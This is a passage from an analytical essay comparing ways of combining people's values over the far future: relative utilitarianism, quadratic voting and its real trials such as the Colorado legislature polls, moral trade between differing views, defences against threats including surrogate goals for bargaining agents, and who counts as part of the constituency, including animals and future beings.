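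The group could also drop the condition that everyone must gain. John said he was more attached to the priority that Nash's product gives to people with low scores than to the rest of the method. The group could then use B on a tenth of the planets even if A would otherwise cover all of them. Each nature-lover's score would fall from 10 to 9.8, a small loss compared with the dissenter's gain from 0 to 0.9. But the nature-lovers would have no selfish reason to take part, which John regretted. His defence of deep democracy depends heavily on people preferring it to the default, so he would need to persuade those who lose that the compromise is fair.

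### Equalising the scales before adding

Economists call the method in the worked choice relative utilitarianism. It rescales everyone's scores to the same range before adding them up. Like Nash's rule, it gives no extra influence to someone who multiplies all their scores by 11. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They argued that a group's ranking of two options can't depend only on how people rank those two, because we can tell how strongly someone prefers one only by comparing both with other options.

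In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) reach the same rule by adding a condition to Harsanyi's. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two options, and everyone else is indifferent, society should be indifferent between the options. They measure strength with gambles between a person's best and worst outcomes. They admit that this treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't, and defend it as an ethical judgement.

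The result still depends on which options set the scale, as it did when hedonium was added to the list. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example in which four children get 1,001 toys each if a fifth dies of an illness, or 1,000 each if the fifth is cured. If these are the only options on the scale, losing one toy counts as much as dying, and the four children's interests outweigh the fifth's. If the scale also includes the possibility of each of the other four dying, the missing toy hardly matters and the fifth child survives. This seems clearly better, but someone then has to decide which possibilities to include.

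In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred adding up equalised scores to Nash bargaining, partly because of the problems with coin tosses and separate issues. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call it an open question which is better.

If John used relative utilitarianism and counted only enlightened preferences, his process would be a form of enlightened preference utilitarianism, provided that giving everyone's preferences the same range is the right way to compare people. But he would lose much of what attracted him to bargaining. In the galaxy example, every division has the same total after rescaling, so an equal split is no better than giving everything to one person. With 999 people against one, hedonium gets nothing. In the worked choice, A still wins, and the dissenter gains nothing by agreeing to it.

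## Quadratic voting: measuring how much people care

Nash's rule gives a person's strongest wishes little more weight than their weaker ones. John disliked this, and thought quadratic voting might do better. Under quadratic voting, people buy votes for or against a proposal, and the price is the square of the number of votes. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical city that proposes new bicycle lanes. Residents buy votes on either side, the side with more votes wins, and the city returns the money to residents or spends it on the project.

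### Why the price is a square

Suppose a voter gains $u$ if their side wins, each extra vote has a chance $p$ of changing the result, and a credit is worth $\lambda$ to them. Buying $v$ votes then brings an expected net gain of

$$puv - \lambda v^2.$$

A little more voting power adds $pu$ per vote to the benefit and $2\lambda v$ to the cost. The voter keeps buying until these are equal, which happens at

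$$v = \frac{p}{2}\cdot\frac{u}{\lambda}.$$

Each voter therefore buys votes in proportion to the strength of their preference divided by the value of a credit. If $p$ and $\lambda$ are the same for everyone, the side with more to gain in total buys more votes and wins. In the worked choice, this weights votes by stakes. The result matches the utilitarian sum: A (nature as it is) wins when the 49 nature-lovers score B (nature without suffering) at 8, and B wins when they score it at 9.9.

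Other prices don't have this property. If every vote cost the same, people would buy either none or as many as they could afford. If the price were the cube of the number of votes, purchases would rise only with the square root of the stake. A would then win the second version by about 15.5 to 3, even though B has the higher total.

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, asked whether the argument still works when voters act strategically. In their model, members of a group buy votes with money to choose between two options. Each person knows their own stake but not anyone else's, and the stakes are drawn independently from a bounded distribution that everyone knows. Near a tie, the outcome is a mix of the two options instead of an abrupt switch from one to the other. Under these conditions, the expected share of welfare lost to wrong decisions approaches zero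 as the group grows.

The proof is harder than the simple argument suggests, because $p$ isn't quite the same for everyone. If the side with more to gain bought enough votes to be certain of winning, nobody would have a reason to pay for votes. If it bought very few, many opponents could each profitably overturn the result alone. When the outcome switches sharply enough near a tie, the leading side ends up buying just enough votes to deter all but the most extreme opponents. Such an extremist would buy enough votes to win alone, but the chance that one exists is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the group.

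In this case, a typical voter among a million people buys about a millionth of a vote. Real people are unlikely to be so careful. Anyone who spends a few dollars just to make a statement could outvote many thousands of people who follow the theory.

### Money or equal budgets

When people pay with money, the number of votes they buy also depends on their wealth. Suppose the dissenter is poor, and a dollar is worth twice as much to them as to the others. They buy half as many votes, so in the second version A wins 4.9 to 4.5 instead of losing 4.9 to 9. Lalley and Weyl's result concerns what people are willing to pay, which matches total utility only if money is worth the same to everyone.

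To remove the influence of wealth, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos suggested giving everyone the same number of credits to spend across several votes. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, worked out a formal version for choices with many options. A credit's value is now whatever else it could buy on the ballot. If someone has 100 credits and thinks each vote is equally likely to matter on every issue, their votes on issue $j$ are

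$$v_j = \frac{10\,u_j}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_m^2}},$$

where $u_1$ to $u_m$ are their stakes in the $m$ issues. Someone with a stake of 9 in one issue and none in any other casts 10 votes on it. Someone with stakes of 9 and 12 in two issues casts 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second. Both care equally about the first issue, but the person with fewer other concerns has more influence over it. Multiplying all of someone's stakes by 11 changes nothing, as in relative utilitarianism.

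Suppose the dissenter spends all 100 credits on B, for 10 votes. If each of the 49 spends 4 credits on A, they cast 2 votes each and win by 98 to 10. If each spends only 0.04 credits, they cast 0.2 votes each, or 9.8 in all, and lose. So B wins only if the nature-lovers each spend about 1/2,500 of their budgets or less on the question. Many real systems sell only whole votes, so ten nature-lovers casting one vote each would be enough for a tie.

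The other issues on the ballot are essential because they give people another use for their credits. If A against B were the only question, everyone with a preference would spend all their credits on it, and A would win by 490 to 10 in both versions of the example, just as under majority rule.

### Exaggeration, strategy and collusion

Score voting, also called range voting, is a simpler way to measure intensity. People score every option, and the highest total wins. With honest scores from 0 to 10, this total is the sum in the worked choice. But voters give up nothing by exaggerating. If the 49 value B at 9.9 but all report 9.8, B's total falls to 489.2, just below A's 490, and A wins. If both sides then push their scores to the ends of the scale, A wins by 490 to 10, the same outcome as a majority vote.

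Nash's rule has the same weakness. With a baseline score of 0, it puts B on a tenth of the planets if the nature-lovers honestly give B a score of 8. If they instead claim that B is worth 0 to them, B gets only a fiftieth of the planets.

Quadratic voting discourages exaggeration, because credits spent on one issue can't be spent on another. But votes still don't directly measure how much people care. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) shows that a voter who knows how others have divided their votes can work out the best way to divide their own, which depends on what the others do. Suppose someone cares equally about two issues, but an extra vote is four times as likely to decide the first. With 100 credits, they should cast about 9.7 votes on the first and 2.4 on the second. Someone who opposes A but expects it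 to get 98 votes should spend their credits on other issues, and the count would then show no opposition to A.

Georgescu and colleagues point out that with three or more options, people may also have a reason to vote more strongly for a compromise than for their favourite. The dissenter likes C (no nature) best, but might put every vote on B because C has no chance. Score voting never gives people a reason to score another option above their favourite.

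Groups can also cheat by spreading votes across their members. One person must spend 100 credits to cast ten votes, but ten people can cast one each for 10 credits in all. In the worked example, if the dissenter persuaded the 50 indifferent people to spend 4 credits each on B, they would add 100 votes, and B would win by 110 to 98.

People can even gain by colluding with their opponents. In an example from Georgescu and colleagues, three people cast 7, 5 and 1 votes for a proposal, while two cast 9 and 1 against it. Together, the five spend 157 credits on a net 3 votes in favor. If they agree to cancel their opposing votes, they can cast the same net 3 votes for 5 credits and spend the rest on other things.

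Complete secrecy is the main protection against collusion, because colluders can't check whether the others kept their promises. Glen Weyl has argued that only a large coalition could spoil the result in a big electorate. For California, Georgescu and colleagues mention a coalition of about 6,000 people, the square root of the population. But parties and churches routinely organise more people than that. The evidence on individual manipulation is more encouraging. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) reports 10,000 simulated rounds in which attacks by single voters changed the results less under quadratic voting than under rules that took the mean or median vote.

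### What happened when people used it

Most of the evidence comes from surveys. Researchers usually measure opinions on a Likert scale, which offers a few answers such as "strongly in favour". In 2016, Quarfoot and colleagues asked Americans about ten policies, including abortion and the minimum wage. They randomly assigned 1,095 people to a seven-point Likert scale, 1,048 to quadratic voting with 100 credits, and 1,055 to the Likert scale followed by quadratic voting.

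Among people who used both methods, 13.1% gave the most extreme Likert answer on at least eight policies, but only 7.2% cast three or more votes on that many. The credit limit partly explains this gap, since three votes on each of eight policies use up 72 credits. Participants' behaviour is more informative. At the end, they could ask how to take action on each issue, and strong supporters of a policy did so about 42% of the time under either method. Quadratic voting also distinguished among these supporters, since those who cast three votes were less likely to ask than those who cast more.

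In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) tested whether votes predict behaviour that costs people money. They surveyed 3,551 Americans using a Likert scale, a Likert scale with an extra question about personal importance, or quadratic voting. Respondents could then pledge part of a possible $100 lottery prize to campaign groups on either side of gun control or immigration. Quadratic votes predicted these pledges better than Likert answers did.

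Four months later, 1,569 of the respondents did further tasks, such as writing to their senators. Quadratic votes were clearly better than Likert answers at predicting how much effort people put into letters about abortion, but in one analysis the two were almost equal for letters about the minimum wage. Across the later tasks, the researchers couldn't show that quadratic voting did better than the Likert scale with the question about importance. Quadratic voting also had a higher dropout rate, 6% compared with 1%.

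These results seem to depend on squared prices as well as a limited budget. *I can show what I really like* describes two randomised experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. According to a summary by the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), results didn't differ significantly from those of a Likert scale when people had a budget but paid the same price for every vote, or when they paid squared prices without a budget.

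Better measurement doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?* (Bassetti, Chen and Dias) cites a laboratory study by Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang that found quadratic voting more efficient than majority rule. Casella and a co-author (2019) used Californians' opinions on four ballot initiatives to simulate two sets of 10,000 elections. Quadratic voting produced higher average welfare than both majority rule and a system that gives each voter one bonus vote for the issue of their choice. But it more often let a minority win when the majority had more to lose.

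In a pilot in Brisbane, Bassetti and colleagues sent city councillors summaries of either quadratic or Likert surveys of residents. They compared residents' preferences with councillors' votes on ten issues, both scaled from 0 to 1. A one-point rise in residents' support went with a rise of 0.74 in councillors' support in the quadratic group and 0.71 in the Likert group. The pilot found no detectable difference between the groups, but with fewer than 30 councillors it could easily have missed one.

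The best-known political trial of quadratic voting took place in Colorado. In 2018, Democrats in the state House each voted for 15 bills they wanted to fund. Representative Chris Hansen complained of a "big blob" of bills with similar support, according to *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* by RadicalxChange, which helped run the later polls. By April 2019, The Colorado Sun reported, legislators had $40 million to spend and had to choose among more than 100 bills with a total cost of over $120 million.

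That spring, 41 House Democrats received 100 credits each to spend on 107 bills. Nobody spent everything on one bill, and many spread their votes thinly, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*. A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin. The polls continued until 2023, although leaders sometimes overrode the rankings. Legislators evidently found the method usable, and it gave them a clear order of priorities. Nobody ran a comparison to test whether they funded better bills as a result.

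In January 2024, a Denver judge ruled that the anonymous polls broke Colorado's open-meetings law. The Democrats could continue only if they made each lawmaker's votes public, The Colorado Sun reported. Publishing votes removes the secrecy that protects quadratic voting from collusion. Secrecy is acceptable when citizens vote, but they have good reason to want to know how their representatives vote. The Democrats then switched to a simpler poll in which each lawmaker picked a fixed number of bills. Only 34 of 46 House Democrats and 12 of 23 Senate Democrats took part, according to Colorado Politics' *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* (2024).

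### Whose preferences, and on what scale

Quadratic voting gives more votes to people who care more, whether or not they know more. When votes are bought with money, a misleading campaign that makes a policy's supporters twice as alarmed can double their votes. Under majority rule, the same campaign would gain nothing unless it also won converts or got more people to vote. A nature-lover who has never thought about how wild animals live also has no special reason to find out before spending 4 credits on A.

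The budget may encourage some reflection. In the 2016 survey, people revised their answers on about a third of the policies under quadratic voting, compared with 8% on the Likert scale. Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that having to choose can help people realise what they care about most. But this is a long way from the full information that enlightened preferences require.

People may also vote when they have no preference. Quarfoot and colleagues found that surprisingly few people cast zero votes on an issue, and suspected that some had spent leftover credits on policies they felt neutral about. If each of the 50 indifferent people in the worked choice cast one vote for A or B at random, the two sides would typically differ by about 7 votes, which is close to the dissenter's total of 10.

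When people buy votes with money, quadratic voting approximates the sum of what they would pay. If they get equal budgets of credits instead, it comes closer to a form of relative utilitarianism that adds up people's actual preferences, each measured against that person's other concerns on the ballot. Cavaillé and colleagues ask whether two people who both spend 9 credits on a policy care about it equally, which the votes alone can't show. The result would match enlightened preference utilitarianism only if voters were already enlightened, agreed about how likely their votes were to matter, and had equally important concerns elsewhere on the ballot.

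Even then, the rule wouldn't guarantee every value a place in the future. In the example with one hedonium enthusiast among 1,000 people, 100 credits buy the enthusiast at most 10 votes, however strong the preference. The others win if they each cast slightly more than 0.01 votes against hedonium. Voting separately on each of 1,000 galaxies wouldn't help. If the enthusiast spent everything on one galaxy and the others spread their credits evenly, hedonium would lose there by about 316 votes to 10, and the others would win the remaining galaxies unopposed.

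## Moral trade: dividing the future by exchange

If the hedonium enthusiast owned one of those 1,000 galaxies, they could fill it with hedonium or swap it for something they wanted more, without having to win a vote. This is the appeal of the commenter's suggestion that trade already does much of what John wants from deep democracy. What people get by trading depends on what they want and how much they will give up for it, and nobody has to collect and combine everyone's preferences. The commenter also doubted that life without a central process would be chaotic. Countries have no government above them, but war is so destructive that even hostile neighbours usually do better by making a deal.

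### Trading with people who disagree

In *Moral Trade*, Toby Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty, and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Paul thinks the several hundred dollars she gives each year are well worth a little inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Both think the trade makes the world better, even though neither has changed the other's mind.

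A moral trade, in this sense, makes the world better according to both parties' moral views. Ord's definition is wider and includes deals in which one side gains only money or comfort, as when Victoria pays a stranger to stop eating meat.

Even people with opposite views on an issue can trade. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to campaigns on opposite sides of a gun control bill. Their donations would cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. The deal can still work if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca would then value the two campaign donations together at $500 for her side, so she should agree if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign.

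Such deals are rare. Websites in 2000 and 2004 helped Americans in different states swap presidential votes. Repledge, a site for cancelling opposing political donations, closed before the 2012 election without completing any trades, presumably because of legal doubts. Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Paul might eat meat in secret, but each friend could put down a deposit and lose it if they cheated. Victoria would find it harder to tell whether Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, in which case she would gain nothing from the deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make contracts reliably enforceable and deals easy to find. That would help prevent cheating, but Victoria still couldn't learn from the contract whether Paul would have given up meat without it.

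### Nearby stars and distant galaxies

If only a narrow range of futures is close to the best, Moorhouse and MacAskill think we are most likely to reach one through trade and compromise between moral views. In their main example, most people have common-sense moral views, and a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being in the universe as possible. The majority turn the Milky Way into the society they want, and the utilitarians use all the other reachable galaxies, so each group gets a future close to its ideal.

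Suppose 100 people each own 1% of every galaxy in a universe of 1,000 galaxies. One is a utilitarian who values all galaxies equally. The other 99 share the same values, and for them the Milky Way has 99.5% of the universe's value. Without trade, the 99 get 99% of what they want and the utilitarian gets 1%. If they trade so that the 99 own the whole Milky Way and the utilitarian owns the rest, the 99 get 99.5% and the utilitarian gets 99.9%.

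If everyone scores their ideal future at 1, this division also has the highest total. If the 99 took the distant galaxies, they would gain a combined 99 × 0.005 = 0.495, and the utilitarian would lose 0.999.

The two methods give different results if the 99 care somewhat more about distant galaxies, so that these have 5% of the total value for them. Taking these galaxies from the utilitarian then gains the 99 a combined 4.95 and loses the utilitarian 0.999, so maximising the sum leaves the utilitarian with nothing. Under trade, the utilitarian can refuse any deal that is worse than keeping 1% of everything. They could exchange their share of the Milky Way for up to a fifth of the distant galaxies, and the 99 would refuse to give more. Trade therefore comes closer than maximising the sum to fulfilling John's promise that every value will have some place in the future, at least for values whose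 supporters own something.

Location is only one source of gains from trade. Some groups might want planets to live on while others want energy from stars, and some might be happier than others to wait for their resources. Some views are also easy to satisfy fully, and Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend giving them a small fraction of all resources because this would achieve so much by those views' standards.

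Groups would have to make such deals early. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) calculates that a message from the edge of our supercluster of galaxies would take 55 million years to reach a congress at its centre. The inhabitants of a distant galaxy could also destroy any inspectors sent to check that they were keeping their promises. He suggests dividing the universe before anyone sends out the first probes, or sending every faction to every galaxy so that they can keep one another in check.

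### Hybrid goods

Two groups can also gain by using the same resources for both their aims. If hedonists value bliss and another group values wisdom, they might create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good. If each group owns half the resources and uses them separately, each gets 50% of its ideal. If they instead pool everything to create a shared society that both views rate 90% as good as their ideal, each gets 90%.

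In the worked choice, B, nature without suffering, is a hybrid good. Tomasik describes a similar conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all their suffering, and animal welfarists, who would remove most wild habitats to end it. If each side has an equal chance of winning total control, each expects 50 points out of 100. They might instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Both sides might give this compromise 60 points.

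In the worked choice, suppose again that each of the 50 people with a preference controls 2% of the planets. Without a deal, each nature-lover scores 9.8 and the dissenter 0.2. If the dissenter and one nature-lover agree to use B on both their shares, while all the other planets get A, the dissenter's score rises to 0.36 and every nature-lover's to 9.92, including the 48 who took no part in the deal.

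Excluding the indifferent people, the total rises from 480.4 to 486.4. A utilitarian would use A everywhere, for a total of 490, but trade stops when somebody would lose.

Trade can also stop short of the utilitarian outcome when only the dissenter would gain from continuing. If the nature-lovers score B at 9.9, the utilitarian outcome is B on every planet, with a total of 494.1. Everyone would prefer that to no deal. But after the same small swap, each nature-lover already scores 9.996 and would lose by going further, so the total stays at about 490.2. Whether people reach the utilitarian outcome therefore depends on which deal they make first.

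Hybrid goods also affect bargaining power. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants paperclips and another, half as powerful, that wants staples. Without hybrid goods, we might expect the second faction to get a third of the resources. If it can design staples with room for paperclips inside, it can offer to include paperclips in exchange for more than a third.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are much less hopeful about trade between views that value resources linearly, care equally about all times, and each need a very particular use of resources. A compromise between two such views might be only 10% as good, by the standards of either, as the use that view considers best. Two groups with half the resources each would then rather work separately. Superficially similar views may gain the least from trade. For example, Annie and Bob both want worship, but of different gods, and no act of worship serves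 both. Either could probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

Some agents would prefer a gamble to a fair division. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size. For them, a 50% chance of using all the matter in the universe is worth twice as much as being guaranteed half of it. He thinks such agents are rare.

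Linear values may become more common as people get richer and satisfy their other wants, so it matters how many resources the best moral view starts with. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If they are one person in 1,000 overall, they would be one in 100 of that group. That is a better starting position, but it would still leave them with a small share of the resources if trade adds little.

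### Wealth as a voting weight

Enlightened preference utilitarianism counts everyone equally, whereas trade gives more influence to people who own more. Tomasik accepts that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", however much we dislike it. John made equal wealth a condition of his support for markets.

Ann and Tom want to divide 100 planets and 100 stars. Ann gets 3 points from each planet and 1 from each star, and Tom gets 1 from each planet and 3 from each star. The table compares the outcomes when Ann starts with 90% of each resource and when each of them starts with half.

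| Starting shares | | Ann's score | Tom's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 90%, Tom 10% | Without trade | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Ann 90%, Tom 10% | At market prices | 360 | 120 | 480 |
| Half each | Without trade | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Half each | At market prices | 300 | 300 | 600 |

In the unequal case, one planet trades for three stars, so Tom swaps his 10 planets for 30 stars. Ann neither gains nor loses at this rate, but she could hold out for a better one. In the equal case, they swap 50 planets for 50 stars, and each ends up with everything they like best. This division has the highest possible total.

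But equal wealth doesn't generally produce the utilitarian result. If Tom's scores were all 10 times as high, maximising the sum would mean giving him everything, but neither the market division nor the division under Nash's rule would change.

A classic theorem of Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale explains this. As *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) restates it, people with budgets $b_1$ to $b_n$ who trade at market prices end up with the division that maximises

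$$u_1^{b_1} \times u_2^{b_2} \times \dots \times u_n^{b_n}.$$

The theorem applies when doubling everything a person has also doubles their utility. With equal budgets, this division maximizes the product of utilities, so it is the Nash solution with everyone's gains measured from zero. With unequal budgets, each person's budget acts as their voting weight. *Matching Markets* (2021) notes that replacing one buyer with two who have the same tastes and the same combined budget changes nothing. Someone with $1 billion therefore has as much influence as a million like-minded people with $1,000 each.

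The resemblance to Nash bargaining depends on that zero starting point. If Ann and Tom bargained by Nash's rule from their unequal holdings, Ann would score about 373 and Tom 80, so Tom would do worse than in the market. If they started with equal holdings, they would score 300 each under either Nash's rule or the market.

The theorem also assumes that people care only about what they receive themselves, which isn't true of many moral values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses outcomes that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose 1,000 people each value spending their own money on themselves at 1, and value the same amount spent on ending factory farming, by anyone, at 0.01. Each does better by spending on themselves, whatever the others do. But if they all paid for the moral cause, each would get 10 instead of 1. Swaps between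 pairs of people won't achieve this. Forethought suggests using taxation, but that would require the kind of central process that some people wanted to avoid.

Moral trade also differs from enlightened preference utilitarianism because people trade on the preferences they have now. If a fully informed Paul would object to factory farming, a utilitarian would count that objection, whereas Victoria has to pay him to act on it. Waiting until everyone has reflected might fix this, but it could also make people harder to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that nobody yet knows what they would want after reflection, so people might agree to a widely accepted way of reflecting more readily now than after they know the results.

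### Threats

Moral trade can reward bad behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that Victoria will pay him to stop. Ord thinks this could remove much of the benefit of moral trade in some areas, but that people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good. This is a weaker defence against threats, because the victim of a threat never made an offer that they could withdraw.

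In an example from Forethought's essay, Bob cares a lot about animal mistreatment and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he agrees, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. The deal can still look like a mutually beneficial trade, because Bob may prefer giving her the resources to letting the animals suffer.

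Alice could also threaten to withhold something good. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about this, because threatening to cause a specific harm usually gives her more leverage with the same resources.

Threats can give people far more influence than their wealth would. Suppose Alice owns 0.1% of all resources, and Bob and his allies own the rest. If a given amount of resources can do 100 times as much harm, by Bob's standards, as it can do good, Alice can threaten harm as bad as losing 10% of the future's value. Bob's side would do better to give her 9% of everything than to let her carry out the threat. Equal starting wealth therefore doesn't guarantee equal influence. A utilitarian adding up preferences would give Alice's threat no extra weight, since she doesn't want the harm she threatens.

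The greatest danger is that people carry out their threats, perhaps because a victim refuses to pay or doesn't believe them. If they spend a fraction $t$ of all resources on doing so, and harms weigh $k$ times as much as goods, the value of the future is

$$V = (1-t) - kt,$$

where 1 is the value with no threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the case in which $t$ is 1%. If goods and harms weigh equally, the future loses only 2% of its value. If harms weigh 100 times as much, its value is −0.01, so it is worse than nothing. With $k = 10$, it would take about 9% of resources to cancel out all the good.

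Harms might weigh more than benefits for several reasons. Some moral views give suffering more importance than happiness. On others, there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad. Or terrible things might take fewer resources to create than good things of the same importance. I think this makes threats a serious objection to relying on trade alone, because a small minority could do most of the damage even if nearly everyone else traded honestly. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

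### Protection against threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill think we should try hard to prevent such threats even if this requires sacrifices, but they admit they haven't studied the problem closely. There is little public research on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

The law is the obvious protection against threats. Most legal systems punish threats of violence, and many recognise that people may sign contracts under duress. But it is hard to separate threats from ordinary bargaining. Suppose a farmer says he plans to expand a cruel but legal factory farm, and asks for money not to. He could be giving up a real business opportunity, or he could have invented the plan to get money from people who care about animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that existing laws still allow some threats that would destroy a lot of value, which suggests that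 it may be very difficult to draw an objective line. Groups that expect to profit from threats also have a reason to oppose a stricter law.

Bob could instead commit to never giving in. If Alice believes him, she gains nothing by threatening him. If she doesn't, or if she has already made a commitment she can't undo, the animals suffer.

Tobias Baumann proposed a different method, called surrogate goals, in 2017. Bob gives the AI agent that bargains for him an extra goal, such as preventing anyone from making a certain kind of harmless metal disc. The agent treats making these discs as just as bad as mistreating animals, and responds to threats of either in the same way. If Alice threatens to make discs instead and carries out her threat, no animals suffer.

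This works only if Alice believes that the agent really cares about the discs and she has some reason to threaten them rather than the animals. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), a paper on agents built from language models, mentions that Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the animals. But if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal, this would change how the agent responded to her threats against the animals, perhaps for the worse. According to the paper, an advantage of surrogate goals is that, unlike a commitment never to give in, they don't harm the person making the threat. Alice therefore has no reason to resist them, but Bob still has to pay her as much as before.

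## Animals, future people and digital minds: who is counted

In Alice's threat against Bob, the animals own nothing and can't bargain, so what happens to them depends on how much Bob cares about them. Moral trade leaves out anyone with nothing to offer, and an election leaves out anyone without a vote. A method's constituency is the set of beings whose preferences it counts. In the worked example, the constituency has so far been 100 people, although the decision is about the lives of wild animals.

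### Who votes on who votes

John wants everyone to have a say, but somebody has to decide who counts as everyone, and the process can't do this for itself. An assembly could vote on whether to admit chimpanzees, but it would need members before it could hold the vote. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. (This is Seth Baum, not Steingrüber's co-author.)

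Political theorists call this the boundary problem. According to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, they wrote very little about it before Robert Dahl and Frederick Whelan took it up in the 1980s. *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) uses the example of a treaty to settle the conflict in Northern Ireland. Voters in Northern Ireland, in the whole of Ireland and in the whole United Kingdom might each give a different answer. A referendum to choose between these electorates wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would have to decide who could vote in it.

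Utilitarians normally count every being that has preferences. This answer is clear, but it is a moral claim that they have to defend by argument. They can't derive it by adding up everyone's preferences about whom to count, because they would first have to decide whose preferences to include.

Baum thinks anyone who designs an AI to follow society's values has to make three choices: whose values to include (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers can't leave these choices to the AI, because the choices determine how the AI would work out an answer.

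Each choice can greatly change the result. Giving standing only to adults excludes children, and about a quarter of humanity is under 15. On measurement, Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6% a year, a gain in 50 years counts about 22 times as much as the same gain today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Much of this variation seems to come from how researchers asked the question. Microsoft's chatbot Tay illustrates the effect of aggregation. It learned from everyone who wrote to it, so a vocal minority taught it obscenities by writing often.

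Baum concludes that these choices can matter more than whether an AI follows society's values or a specified moral theory. The two kinds of AI may behave alike if both count future generations, while two AIs that follow society's values may behave very differently if only one of them counts future generations.

### Animals

A popular answer to the boundary problem is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. A narrower alternative, the all-subjected principle, includes only those who must obey the decision. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, thinks that in an ideal world there need be no limit on who gets a vote.

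Read literally, the all-affected principle includes frogs. *Defining the demos* (2012) rejects this way of drawing the boundary, arguing that democracy is about people's agency. On this view, only agents can have a vote, and frogs have interests but are not agents. We protect them instead by limiting what voters may do to them.

Animals need only have preferences to count in the utilitarian sum. Suppose 15 animals will be sent to the new planets under either A, nature as it is, or B, nature without suffering, and each scores A at 2 and B at 8. If B is chosen over A, the people lose 89 points in total and the animals gain 15 × 6 = 90, so B has the higher total once the animals are counted.

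This result depends on counting the animals' interests twice, once directly and once through the dissenter, who prefers B for their sake. Without the dissenter, the people would lose 98 points, more than the animals gain. A utilitarian who accepted Dworkin's objection to external preferences would therefore choose A.

In a democracy of present people, the animals influence the result only through voters who care about them. A still wins 49 to 1, and B can win only if at least 25 of the 49 nature-lovers come to prefer it. Even if each animal had a vote, and somebody cast it correctly, A would win 49 to 16.

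Nash's rule gives the animals much more power. When we measured gains from a score of 0, it put B on a tenth of the planets, but with the 15 animals included, it puts B on all of them. Dividing every animal's scores by a million wouldn't change this, because the result doesn't depend on the units. The rule therefore avoids comparing a beetle's gains with a person's, but a large number of beetles could dominate the bargain.

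An animal's enlightened preferences are also hard to determine. Baum notes that we don't know what it is like to be a cow or a frog, so programmers would have to make sweeping assumptions to infer their values from behaviour or brain scans. A fully informed frog would be so unlike a real frog that we might learn nothing from its wishes about what is good for real frogs.

### Beings who don't exist yet

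In the example so far, the animals exist whatever the group decides. But if nature has yet to grow on the new planets, its animals will exist only under A or B. The all-affected principle then can't identify the voters before the vote, because the vote determines whether there are many animals left out, as under A, or none, as under C (no nature). Even the choice between A and B may affect which animals are born. Giving a vote to every being that might exist would avoid this problem, but most of those voters would never exist.

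Baum considers a similar case involving posthumans, people whom technology has greatly changed. He suggests that an AI could balance their desire to come into existence against our desire to stay human. But if posthumans never exist, they never have that desire, so we can't frustrate it.

Preference utilitarians disagree about how to count lives that might be created. On the total view, we add up satisfaction and subtract frustration across every life that would exist, while on a person-affecting view we count only what happens to particular beings. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) quotes Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". Some philosophers hold an asymmetric view, on which we have reason to avoid creating miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones.

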